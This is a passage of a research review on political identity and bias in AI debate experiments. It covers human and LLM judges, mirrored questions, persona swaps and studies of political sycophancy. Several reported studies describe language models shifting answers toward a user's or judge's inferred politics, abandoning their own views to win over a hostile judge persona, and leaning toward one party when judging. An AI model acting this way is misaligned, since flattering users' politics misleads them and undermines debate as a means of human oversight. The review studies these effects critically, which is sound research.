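| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate helped the two groups almost equally. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges benefited most, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures compare final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Most of the difference arises because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. Mainstream judges began with the right answer and gave it up in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debate sessions. Sceptics changed their answers in similar ways in both conditions.

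Rahman and colleagues tested the difference with mixed-effects logistic regressions, which include a separate term for each judge's general tendency to be right. In consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of a correct answer were 0.70 times those of sceptics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.10. In debate they were 1.10 times those of sceptics, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.71. A combined model estimated the interaction between belief group and procedure:

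logit(p) = β0 + β1 Belief + β2 Procedure + β3 (Belief × Procedure) + β4 LLM experience + u

In this formula, logit(p) is the log odds of a correct answer, and u is the term for the individual judge. The estimated interaction was an odds ratio of 1.55, meaning that mainstream judges' odds of a correct answer, relative to sceptics', were about one and a half times as high in debate as in consultancy. The interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), so the data are compatible with no interaction or with one nearly twice as large as the estimate.

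Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalise performance across belief groups. Their percentages show only that debate left a small gap almost unchanged, at 2.2 points before and 2.1 after, whereas in consultancy sceptics went from 4.1 points behind to 8.4 points ahead. The difference in debate was not significant, but its interval runs from 0.71 to 1.71, so this is weak evidence that the groups performed equally.

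The main limitation for the question of political identity is that the regressions predict whether a judge was right, not which side the judge chose. Two groups can be equally accurate and still vote along group lines. Suppose the true answer fits sceptics' views on half the claims and mainstream judges' views on the other half. If each group is right on 90% of the claims where the true answer fits its views and on 50% of the rest, both average 70%. Yet on every claim the groups would differ by 40 percentage points in how often they chose a given side.

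The claims could produce such a pattern. People who doubt masks might be drawn to the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, while people who took the virus seriously might be drawn more to the claim that pregnant women face a higher risk of severe illness. Rahman and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could label each claim by the group it suits and rerun the regression with the side each judge chose as the outcome.

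The study does not measure political identity directly either. Scepticism about COVID-19 is a prior belief, and Kahan advises sorting people by identity instead. The two are related in the United States. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2021) surveyed people in March and December 2020 and found that American conservatives were more likely to hold false beliefs about the virus and to hesitate over vaccination. Polarisation was weaker in Canada and the UK. But we cannot infer the politics of 34 sceptics from an association across thousands of people.

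Rahman and colleagues recorded whether each judge was conservative, liberal or moderate, and they controlled for this in the consultancy regression. In the debate regression they replaced it with whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, partly because of stepwise selection, a procedure that keeps or drops variables according to how well the model fits, and partly because other research links residence to beliefs about COVID-19. The debate results therefore include no estimate for political stance, and the combined model contains neither variable. Political stance may have been dropped because it did little to predict accuracy, but it could still have affected which side judges chose.

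Two other features of the design make the comparison between debate and consultancy less reliable. Every judge did consultancy first, so judges had more practice by the time they reached the debates. The researchers also picked the 51 debate judges for thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning, qualities that might make people more responsive to good arguments. Accuracy before the discussion was similar in the two conditions (63.2% and 61.4%), which suggests that the selected judges did not know more to begin with, but they may still have been more open to persuasion.

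The paper also reports two different p-values for the 4.7-point advantage of debate over consultancy among sceptics. The text gives 0.2, which is not significant, while the chart caption gives p < 0.01. The value in the text is much more plausible, since a simple comparison of 69.0% of 216 sessions with 64.3% of 221 gives a p-value of about 0.3.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, which also divided people by whether their starting belief was correct, avoided some of these problems. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect the result, and the study had more participants, which gives a better chance of detecting an interaction. However, the debates were about little-known scientific topics, so people's prior beliefs had no obvious political side.

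The latest version of the paper by Rahman and colleagues adds 184 claims about climate, a subject on which Americans divide more clearly by party, but only LLMs judged them. The researchers labelled 146 of the claims true and 37 false (one is unaccounted for), so a judge who always answered "true" would score about 80%. The LLM judges became more accurate when a single consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Their accuracy was steadier with debate. This is some evidence that the findings on debate and consultancy extend beyond COVID-19, but not that left-leaning and right-leaning people respond to climate debates in the same way.

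### Simulated jurors with different politics

LLM judges are cheap enough for researchers to test thousands of combinations of politics and arguments. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, did this with criminal trials rather than debates. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed cases, which a practising lawyer checked, and twelve juror profiles with ideology scores from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty LLMs then played every juror, with and without a statement from the defendant, and produced 432,000 verdicts. Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crime).

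Comparing the same juror with and without the statement separates two things that a single set of verdicts would mix together:

- Baseline severity is how harsh the juror is on the evidence alone.
- The statement effect is the severity without the statement minus the severity with it, so a positive number means that the statement made the juror more lenient.

Conservative jurors were harsher than neutral ones, and neutral jurors were harsher than liberal ones, both before and after the defendant's statement. This is mostly a difference in baseline, like the 30-point gap the judges in the invented example started with. The response to the statement depended more on the model. In about 60% of the LLMs, the statement moved verdicts in the same direction for jurors of every ideology. In about 70%, conservative jurors changed more than liberal ones. Most verdicts did not change, but 15 of the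 20 models became harsher on average after the statement, sometimes because they treated remorse as an admission.

A difference in baseline severity need not be a bias. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decision-making, judges who jail more defendants and judges who release more may prefer different kinds of error. Jailing more people prevents some crimes but also punishes more people who would not have committed any. A stricter juror in Wu's cases could likewise be more worried about letting a guilty person go free. But the review also cites experimental and observational evidence that ideology can distort how judges assess evidence and precedents, so a gap in severity could come from either preference or bias.

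Wu also tested whether jurors favoured defendants like themselves. For every case, GPT-5.4 created two defendants with the same evidence against them, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who reversed it. Each defendant received a score for how much their background would appeal to conservatives or liberals. Background fit is this score multiplied by the juror's ideology score, so a defendant at +3 has a fit of +12 with a juror at +4 and −12 with a juror at −4. Wu then regressed the statement effect on background fit, the statement's emotional force and the remorse it expressed. Better fit went with a more lenient response in a large majority of the models, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Emotion and remorse had mixed effects.

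This comparison is closer to a test of identity than the ideology gap is, because the evidence against the defendants is the same. The defendants' statements can differ, though, and a juror might reasonably find a statement more believable when it fits the speaker's circumstances. Unlike an AI debate, the trial also has no opposing speaker to answer the defendant.

### Simulated partisans as substitutes for people

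Wu's check with people cannot confirm the ideological pattern. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases. About 70% of their verdicts did not change after the statement, but overall they became slightly harsher, as most models' verdicts did. Nearly all twelve placed themselves between −2 and +2 on the ideology scale, so Wu could not compare strong conservatives with strong liberals. He also dropped background fit from this analysis, partly because people tended to overlook the defendant's background in a written survey, while the models took it into account. If so, simulated jurors may react to identity cues that real readers miss. Wu may have added to this by telling each model that its character's background might affect its decision.

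For a more direct comparison, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the people in their study and asked it to judge the same claims. After debates, the model agreed with the person it was imitating 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% when it had no description of the person. Two judges who were each right on roughly 70% to 77% of claims would agree about 60% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so most of the agreement can be explained without imitation. For sceptics, the description lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%. In consultancy, it raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

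In 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues instructed LLM judges to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each topic, then showed them debates from the same set that people had judged. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the mistaken one. With a mistaken belief, GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The human judges, about half of whom also started with a mistaken general belief, improved by 16 points overall. A study that used Claude Sonnet 4 to simulate partisans could therefore find that debate strengthens existing opinions when the same debates would have corrected people.

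Researchers can still use simulated partisans to rehearse an experiment. A simulation can show that a question is so one-sided that every judge picks the same answer, or that the planned regression cannot recover a difference in baseline severity that the researchers built into the judges. But to measure the partisan gap among people and test whether debate changes it, researchers need human judges whose politics they have recorded.

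## Swapping which political side a question favours

To mirror a question, researchers copy it and swap only the political side that benefits. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning judges does not change which side the question favours. If judges would count a batch of disputed ballots when the votes help their own party but reject the same ballots when they help the other, the quality of the arguments cannot explain the difference.

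Political psychologists have used this design on people for decades, usually with scientific studies, policies or videos as the material. The results are indirect evidence about people who judge AI debates. Tests of LLMs are closer to the subject, but most examine a model answering alone.

### How the test works

Suppose a county election board must decide whether to count 900 postal ballots that voters signed on the wrong line. Debater A argues for counting them, and debater B argues against. The test has four steps:

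1. Run the debate on a version of the question in which most of the ballots come from a district that votes Democratic.
2. Copy the transcript and make the district Republican. Change nothing else, except details such as a politician's name that would give the swap away.
3. Give each judge one version, chosen at random.
4. For each group of judges, take the percentage who pick A when A is the congenial side, the one that helps their own party. Subtract the percentage who pick A when it helps the other party.

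Copying the transcript matters because debaters arguing the mirrored question again might argue better for one party's voters. A difference in the verdicts could then come from the debaters rather than the judges.

| Judges (invented data) | Pick A when the ballots help Democrats | Pick A when the ballots help Republicans | Double standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 left-leaning | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
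| 400 right-leaning | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Partisan gap (left minus right) | 25 points | −5 points | |

A researcher who ran only the Democratic version would find a partisan gap of 25 points. The average gap across the two versions is 10 points, the part that stays the same whoever benefits. Left-leaning judges in this example are more willing to count imperfect ballots, perhaps because they worry more about excluding voters. The other 15 points change sign when the beneficiary changes, so the gap is 10 + 15 = 25 points in the Democratic version and 10 − 15 = −5 points in the other.

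With 200 judges reading each version in each group, chance could raise or lower either double standard by nine or ten points. The score is also a net figure, so at least 15% of the left-leaning judges would have voted differently on the other version, and the true share could be higher if some judges lean against their own party to avoid seeming partisan.

Scoring one judge is harder, because a person who reads both versions will probably notice the swap and try to be consistent. Researchers can instead write many mirrored pairs and show the judge one question from each. Suppose Nora reads 20 questions, and A is her congenial side in ten of them. She picks A in seven of those ten and in four of the other ten, so her score is 30 points. But a judge with no double standard would score 30 points or more in either direction about a quarter of the time by luck. Researchers would need roughly a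 hundred questions of each kind to conclude much about Nora herself.

The test suits questions of value because it doesn't require a known correct answer. The researcher has to assume only that both versions deserve the same verdict, and doesn't need to know whether the board should count the ballots.

### One video and two protests

*‘They Saw a Protest’* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known experiment of this kind, and Kahan used it to illustrate his paradigm. It asked people to act as jurors in a lawsuit in which protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately. Both sides agreed that a video was the key evidence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, the jurors had to decide whether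 the protesters had broken a law against obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone entering or leaving the building.

Half of the jurors thought they were watching a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The other half thought the protesters were outside a campus recruitment centre, objecting to "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that kept openly gay people out of the US military.

Finding a film that fitted both stories was difficult, because the two causes attract people who look very different. In a post for the Cultural Cognition Project, *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, Kahan says the team found no suitable stock footage, so they used scenes from a 2009 visit to Cambridge, Massachusetts, by the Westboro Baptist Church, whose anti-gay pickets draw large counter-demonstrations. They tested the film on judges and lawyers, who believed whichever story they heard. Researchers who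 write mirrored debates would need a similar check, because a debate judge who finds one version implausible may be responding to that instead of the politics.

Kahan and his colleagues sorted the jurors by cultural outlook on two scales. One runs from hierarchical (favouring traditional authority) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (putting the group's needs first). A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, quotes the passage of the paper that gives the share of each group who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians:

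| Jurors' outlook | Saw blocking at the abortion clinic | Saw blocking at the recruitment centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | 35 points |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | 21 points |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | 21 points |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | 31 points |

Every group was more likely to see blocking when the protesters' cause conflicted with its outlook. Hierarchical communitarians were 37 points less likely than egalitarian individualists to see it at the clinic, and 29 points more likely at the recruitment centre. These gaps are in opposite directions and average to 4 points, so nearly all of the disagreement between these groups depended on the cause. Of the other two groups, hierarchical individualists saw more blocking than egalitarian communitarians in both places, so they may also have had a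 broader idea of what counts as blocking.

The percentages are rough. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, count 200 participants in this experiment. If they were spread evenly over four outlooks and two stories, each percentage is based on about 25 people and has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The pattern is more convincing than any single percentage because it appears in all four groups.

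It is also unclear how much the jurors' perceptions changed. Two people can agree about where everyone in the film stood and still disagree about whether to call it blocking, and a juror may know that protesters blocked the door but not want to say so. For AI debate, this uncertainty matters more for fixing the problem than for detecting it, because a developer who trains on verdicts rewards what judges report, whatever they privately saw.

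### Fifty-one experiments combined

Ditto and colleagues had noticed that each party accuses the other of bias. Among 951 American visitors to a psychology website, Democrats rated the average Republican as much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. To find out who was right, Ditto's team combined the results of 51 experiments, with 18,815 participants in total, in a meta-analysis.

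They accepted an experiment only if it met all of these conditions:

- The researchers gave people nearly identical information and changed only whether it suited their politics.
- They measured where each person stood on the left–right scale, and included both sides.
- They asked people to evaluate the information itself, for example the quality of a study or the acceptability of a policy.
- The participants were in the United States.

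These experiments rely on what decision theorists call the principle of invariance, that a judgment should not change when only irrelevant details change. Some experimenters changed the content, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with the results of their capital punishment studies, and others changed the source. Cohen told some Democrats and Republicans that Democrats in Congress supported a welfare policy, and told others that Republicans in Congress supported it. Both groups liked the policy better when they thought their own party supported it.

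Ditto and colleagues expressed each result as a correlation, r, which is 0 when congeniality makes no difference and 1 when it determines the answer.

| Group | Average r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |
| Conservatives minus liberals, compared within each study | 0.009 | −0.020 to 0.038 |

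If answers were yes-or-no and split evenly overall, an r of 0.245 would mean that about 62% of people approve of the information when it suits their side and 38% approve when it does not. The average r was similar whether researchers had changed the content (0.236) or the source (0.251).

The overall effects varied widely around the average, from 0.001 to 0.696, and Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie between practically nothing and about 0.49. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, compared with 0.266 for the published ones. This may mean that journals prefer larger effects, though a statistical check found no sign of such a preference.

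The two sides' averages are nearly equal, but they can differ greatly on particular topics. In Bullock's 2011 experiment on health care, the effect was 0.449 for conservatives and 0.106 for liberals. In a gun control experiment by MacCoun and Paletz, liberals favoured the congenial evidence (0.270) and conservatives favoured the uncongenial evidence (−0.248).

A developer who relies on a politically balanced panel to cancel out partisanship needs the two sides' double standards to be the same size and point in opposite directions. They do in the ballot example, so a panel with equal numbers from each side would pick A 57.5% of the time in both versions. A panel with three left-leaning judges for every right-leaning one would pick A 64% of the time when the ballots help Democrats and 56% when they help Republicans. On other questions one side's double standard may be larger, and the meta-analysis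 gives no way to predict which questions those are.

### Whether the double standard is irrational

Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the original researchers picked issues and materials for other purposes, in ways that tended to avoid differences between liberals and conservatives. They also argue that the pattern in the 51 studies is not an irrational bias, and that it makes no sense to speak of bias without some standard of accuracy and consistency. If a person has good reason to believe something, a study that contradicts it deserves extra suspicion.

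In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) answers that the studies covered many of the fiercest disputes in American politics, including abortion, guns, immigration and health care, and that most of the researchers had no stake in which side came out worse. On rationality, Ditto argues that Bayes' rule lets a person's prior belief affect their final belief, but does not justify using the prior to decide how much weight new evidence gets. Someone who judged every study by whether it agreed with them could never learn that they were wrong.

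Ditto also put the question to 401 ordinary Americans. Each read about one of four findings, such as that people rate a study's methods more highly when its results support their politics. More than 90% called each finding evidence of bias, and liberals and conservatives did not differ. This shows that most people accept the standard the test applies to them, but it can't establish that the standard is correct.

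The stronger part of the reply is a set of cases where a rational explanation seems strained, including the protest film. In an experiment by Claassen and Ensley, people judged the same dirty campaign trick as worse when the other party used it. Expecting opponents to cheat more often is not a reason to judge a given trick more harshly when they use it. In a third case, a study by Kopko and colleagues, Ditto says that people accepted an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote for their own candidate and rejected it for the opponent. But the meta-analysis lists an effect of only 0.041 for that study, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 people.

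Ditto concedes that the argument is weaker for policies. A person who knows little about a proposal may sensibly rely on the endorsement of a party they trust. Many AI debates on public policy would put judges in that position.

### Expectations that change with the swap

Tappin and colleagues object more generally to the usual experiments, which they divide into two designs. In "outcome switching", the same methods lead to a congenial or an uncongenial conclusion. In "party cues", the same information comes with the endorsement of a congenial or an uncongenial source. Either design can prove politically motivated reasoning only if the swap affects people's answers solely through their political motives, which statisticians call the excludability assumption. Tappin and colleagues argue that the designs often violate this assumption because the swap also changes other things that affect reasoning,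 most obviously how well the information fits what the person already believed.

A fair-minded judge can produce a double standard. Suppose she is 80% sure that a policy works, and she reads a study of it that she thinks has an even chance of using sound methods. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is right half the time.

- If the study finds that the policy works, the chance that it is sound rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.25), or 62%.
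- If it finds that the policy fails, the chance falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.25), or 29%.

She rates the same methods 33 points higher when she agrees with the result, and party loyalty plays no part. This also weakens Ditto's reading of Bayes' rule, since a prior belief can legitimately affect the weight of evidence when the judge is unsure how reliable the evidence is.

The ballot question has the same weakness. A right-leaning judge may believe that Democratic campaigns are careless with postal votes, so that misplaced signatures from a Democratic district are more likely to come with other irregularities. Even if she is mistaken, her verdict changes because she expects different facts rather than because she is loyal to her party. The 15 points in the table could come from loyalty, expectation or both.

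### Designs that keep expectations constant

Before recruiting judges, researchers can reduce the problem by showing both versions to a separate group, asking how likely the facts in each one are, and keeping only the pairs that left-leaning and right-leaning people find equally plausible. Ditto cites several laboratory experiments that also equated people's prior beliefs and still found motivated reasoning. Using separate raters also means the judges don't have to state an opinion beforehand.

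It also helps to ask judges a narrower question alongside the verdict, such as whether B answered A's point about the signatures, because their expectations about the two parties affect the answer less. Ditto and colleagues excluded experiments that measured only a general attitude, such as support for capital punishment after reading a study, because prior beliefs ought to affect that attitude. A verdict on a whole debate is close to a general attitude.

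Another option is to follow Kahan's geoengineering experiment, which changed the policies that might follow from the evidence but not the conclusion, so the fit with people's prior beliefs stayed the same. A debate version might keep a factual dispute fixed and change only which party's programme would benefit if debater A were right.

The economist Michael Thaler's experiment on trust in news deals with prior beliefs most directly. Participants first estimated the answer to a factual question with political implications, choosing a number they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their estimate, and judged whether it came from a source that always tells the truth or one that never does. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about the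 source. But Thaler found that people trusted messages more when they favoured their own party.

This method would suit the factual parts of an AI debate, where judges could estimate how many injuries a policy prevents and then hear a debater claim that the number is higher or lower. There is no such midpoint for whether preventing an injury is worth $100,000 of public money. For disputes over values, researchers have to rely on carefully matched pairs and on asking people which differences between the two versions they consider relevant.

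### Mirrored questions for LLM judges

An LLM judge avoids some of these difficulties because it can judge the two versions in separate sessions, without remembering the other one. Researchers can therefore score a single judge exactly as they score a group. Because an LLM's answers vary, they should also run the identical version several times and count only changes beyond that variation as an effect of the swap. An LLM has no party unless researchers give it a judge persona, so there is no congenial side to compare, and the test instead shows whether the LLM leans towards one party.

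In *Beyond Western Politics*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Mistral Large. They wrote pairs of almost identical statements that differed only in the party or leader, and asked the models, "Which sentence is more logically plausible?" They asked the questions three times and varied the order of the statements. In the American pairs, the models linked Democrats to positive descriptions 600 times and to negative ones 43 times, while they linked Republicans to positive descriptions 48 times and to negative ones 580 times. In the Indian pairs, they linked the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party to both positive and negative descriptions more often than any other party.

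These results are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size. Kumar and colleagues also report that between 91.6% and 100% of answers were biased, but this rate reflects how consistently each model chose when it did not refuse. A model with a slight preference that it follows every time would score 100%. The paper reports a 14-fold Democratic advantage in positive descriptions, though the counts give 12.5. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products, and they tested older models.

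The objection by Tappin and colleagues also applies here. The Republican leaders in the pairs were Trump, Nixon and Bush. A model that links Nixon with dishonesty may be drawing on its knowledge of Watergate, which the word "plausible" encourages it to use. The models also saw both statements side by side, whereas judges in a mirrored test see only one.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, studied something closer to debate. They used 619 news articles about political scandals, which Democrats and Republicans had rated for slant from −2 to +2. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus started from opposing partisan positions and discussed each article, while a controller made them less combative over time. Democrats' ratings were on average 0.84 points from the centre, and Republicans' were 0.76. The debates ended 0.12 points from the centre with the controller and 0.38 without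 it. Chang and Chang describe this difference as a 68% narrowing of the partisan gap.

Closeness to the centre is a poor measure of fairness. Two agents who called every article neutral would score a perfect zero, even if some articles were plainly slanted. The test also did not use mirrored articles, so the Democratic and Republican scandals may have differed in seriousness. Researchers could mirror the articles by swapping the parties in each one, then check whether the debate reaches the opposite rating.

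Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political even-handedness in late 2025. Anthropic's method sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposite political standpoints, and a grading model compares how fully and willingly it answered each. OpenAI varies the political slant of its questions on each topic and has a model grade each reply for signs of bias. The companies grade their own products, and their tests measure how a model writes for users. A model could help both sides equally well and still favour one when it has to pick a winner.

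In AI debate, a political lean in an LLM judge may do more damage than a double standard in human judges. A balanced human panel has judges with opposing loyalties. In the training by Kenton and colleagues, one model cast all eight votes on each debate, so a lean towards one party would bias every vote in the same direction.

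## Telling debaters that the judge has a different identity

The tests so far keep the debate fixed and look at how judges respond to it, but debaters can also respond to the judge. A debater told that the judge is conservative may choose different arguments, or word the same ones differently, than it would for a progressive. Its opponent can expose a false claim in the transcript but cannot see what the debater would have written for someone else. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) makes a similar point about AI assistants, that unequal treatment of users appears only when conversations are compared and so is easy to miss. To catch it in AI debate, researchers have to repeat the same debate with different descriptions of the judge.

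### How a persona swap works

The idea for persona swaps comes from hiring research. In a 2004 field experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and randomly varied the applicants' names. Employers called applicants back less often when their names suggested they were Black. In a persona swap, the debater corresponds to the employer and the judge persona corresponds to the name.

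1. Choose a question, assign the debater a side, and write the opponent's statements in advance. In the running example, the debater always argues for sending clinicians to mental-health emergencies.
2. Write judge personas that differ only in politics, such as "a conservative Republican who lives in the city" and "a progressive Democrat who lives in the city". Add a control persona with no politics, "a person who lives in the city".
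3. Have one model write 100 arguments for each persona with the same settings, to allow for random variation.
4. Mix up the arguments for the two political personas and ask readers who haven't seen the personas to guess which one each argument was for.
5. Show those arguments to new judges from both political groups, so that half of each group reads arguments written for the other, and compare the verdicts.

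The researchers write the opponent's statements in advance because a live opponent would react to each new argument, and they could then not tell which debater had caused a difference. But prepared replies soon stop fitting the exchange, so this version of the test works best on opening statements.

A reader who guesses at random in step 4 will be right about half the time and, with 200 arguments, will rarely score above 57%. A score of 70% would therefore show that the debater had tailored its text. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because the reader may have missed subtle tailoring.

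Step 5 measures whether tailoring arguments helps win verdicts. For example, 400 left-leaning and 400 right-leaning judges could each read one argument, picked at random from the 200, followed by the same reply from debater B.

| Judges (invented data) | Pick A after an argument written for the left | Pick A after an argument written for the right |
|---|---|---|
| 400 left-leaning | 70% | 62% |
| 400 right-leaning | 38% | 50% |

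On average, A wins 60% of verdicts from the group it was writing for and 50% from the other group, a gain of 10 points with a margin of error of about 7. The partisan gap is 32 points if everyone reads the arguments written for the left, 12 if everyone reads those written for the right, and 20 if each group reads its own. So a gap measured with a single transcript partly depends on whom the debater was writing for.

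The gain does not show why the tailored arguments worked. The debater may have appealed to group loyalty, or it may have picked out the effects of the policy that each group cares about most.

### Models that choose the judge's side

In their 2025 study of subjective questions, Carro and colleagues told debaters about the judge's persona, but they compared which sides the models chose, not the arguments they wrote for an assigned side. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

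Next, the researchers wrote judge personas by hand to clash with each model's view. For a model that put duty above retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. They told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. As a control, they asked the same question without describing the judge.

The models abandoned their prior view far more often when told the judge had a hostile persona, in both debate and consultancy. McNemar's test, which compares the cases where a model switched only with the persona to those where it switched only without it, gave p-values below 0.0001. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate, so having an opponent had no consistent effect.

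This is direct evidence that debaters use a description of the judge. But it comes from models choosing a side, and most debate experiments assign the sides. A model that switches sides to suit a vindictive judge might argue an assigned side the same way for every judge. The instructions also made winning the goal, so switching was a sensible tactic and doesn't show that the model would give up its view if asked for its honest opinion. Because every persona disagreed with the model, we can't tell how much of the switching came from the persona's opinions and how much from the model being given any description at all.

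The verdicts don't help here either. The debaters saw the persona while they argued, but the LLM that judged the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to be objective. Haiku also tended to favour the same side of a question whoever argued it, with an average agreement of 84.5% across 24 judgments of each question in one debate format. Carro and colleagues think this suggests that Haiku's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts.

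Telling debaters that the judge had a different identity complicates Carro and colleagues' finding that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Haiku's moral views probably resemble those of the other models, so arguments for those views would tend to win more often because Haiku already agreed with them. Arguments written for an imaginary vigilante may also have been less persuasive to Haiku. Carro and colleagues held no debates without a persona, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Their prompts have a blank for the judge's description, so another team could keep the assigned side fixed, fill the blank with different personas and compare the arguments.

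### Whether knowing the judge helps a debater

Rahman and colleagues varied whether the debaters saw the judge's persona. When GPT-4o imitated the people in their COVID-19 study, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters had seen the persona and 77.3% if they had not.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that LLM judges do particularly well when debaters personalise their arguments, but a 1.2-point difference is weak support. If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as in their study with people, chance could easily produce a difference of up to five points.

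The figures also don't show that the debaters ignored the persona. Both debaters had it, so each could have tailored its case to the judge and cancelled out the other's advantage. Accuracy on factual claims, the measure used, can also stay the same while the arguments change a great deal. A more sensitive design would give the persona to one debater at a time and check whether that debater wins more often.

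Some evidence suggests that personal details help an AI persuade people. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants debate online against another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had these details, but not clearly so without them. The participants argued for one side themselves and no second AI answered GPT-4, so the setting is closer to consultancy than to AI debate. Opponents also received the details all together, so the study did not isolate the effect of the political ones.

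### How AI assistants respond to a user's politics

More of the evidence comes from studies of sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to adapt their answers to what a user seems to think. These studies are only indirect evidence about debaters, because an assistant can change its position, while a debater with an assigned side can only change how it argues. But they show which details about a person LLMs respond to, which helps in writing personas.

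Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models to standard political questionnaires, varying only who was asking. For 500 questions that divide Americans by party, they compared each model's answers with Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers.

| Who is asking | Share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
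|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the row above |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The researcher persona hardly changed the answers, so the large shift came from the political content of the other personas, not from the mere presence of an introduction. An experiment that swaps personas needs a control like this one.

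The test also should not treat a missing persona as neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models which answer the person asking wanted to hear, the models picked the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time with no persona and 87% of the time with a progressive persona. They argue that models accommodate an imagined left-leaning questioner by default, which would help explain why the conservative persona had a much bigger effect than the progressive one. They acknowledge that what a model reports about its questioner may not be what drives its answers. Still, a debater told nothing about the judge may also be writing for a particular kind of judge.

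Political labels seem to matter much more than other personal details. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave LLMs survey questions along with invented user biographies that varied ideology, race, gender, age and education. In the eight models they analysed, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, while the other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects. They use the term "ideological mimicry" for the tendency of LLMs to shift towards the politics that a prompt signals.

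Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that wording alone changed models' answers. They asked matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed models. A persona written in one camp's vocabulary could therefore affect a debater through its words as well as through the identity it describes, so researchers should use the same neutral terms for every persona.

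A persona can give the judge's group, the judge's opinions, or both. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested these separately on 13 models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for the left and the right, and asked the models for commentaries. Some prompts added a profile of the user's political group, such as "Committed Conservatives", some added a first-person opinion with no sign of group membership, and some added both. Three LLMs rated each commentary from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

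The group profile alone moved every model towards the views that each model associated with that group. Across the 13 models, those that reacted most to the profile tended to react least to users' stated opinions (rank correlation −0.76). Kimi-K2.5 was the most extreme case, following the profile closely but moving slightly away from stated opinions. When a user labelled a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi-K2.5 still shifted 6.9 points to the right.

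The exact sizes are uncertain because the three raters agreed less when a prompt contained both signals. The instructions also told the model that it was writing for a user with that background, which may have encouraged it to tailor its writing to that user. Even so, a persona that combines a party label with opinions could hide opposite responses to the label and the opinions.

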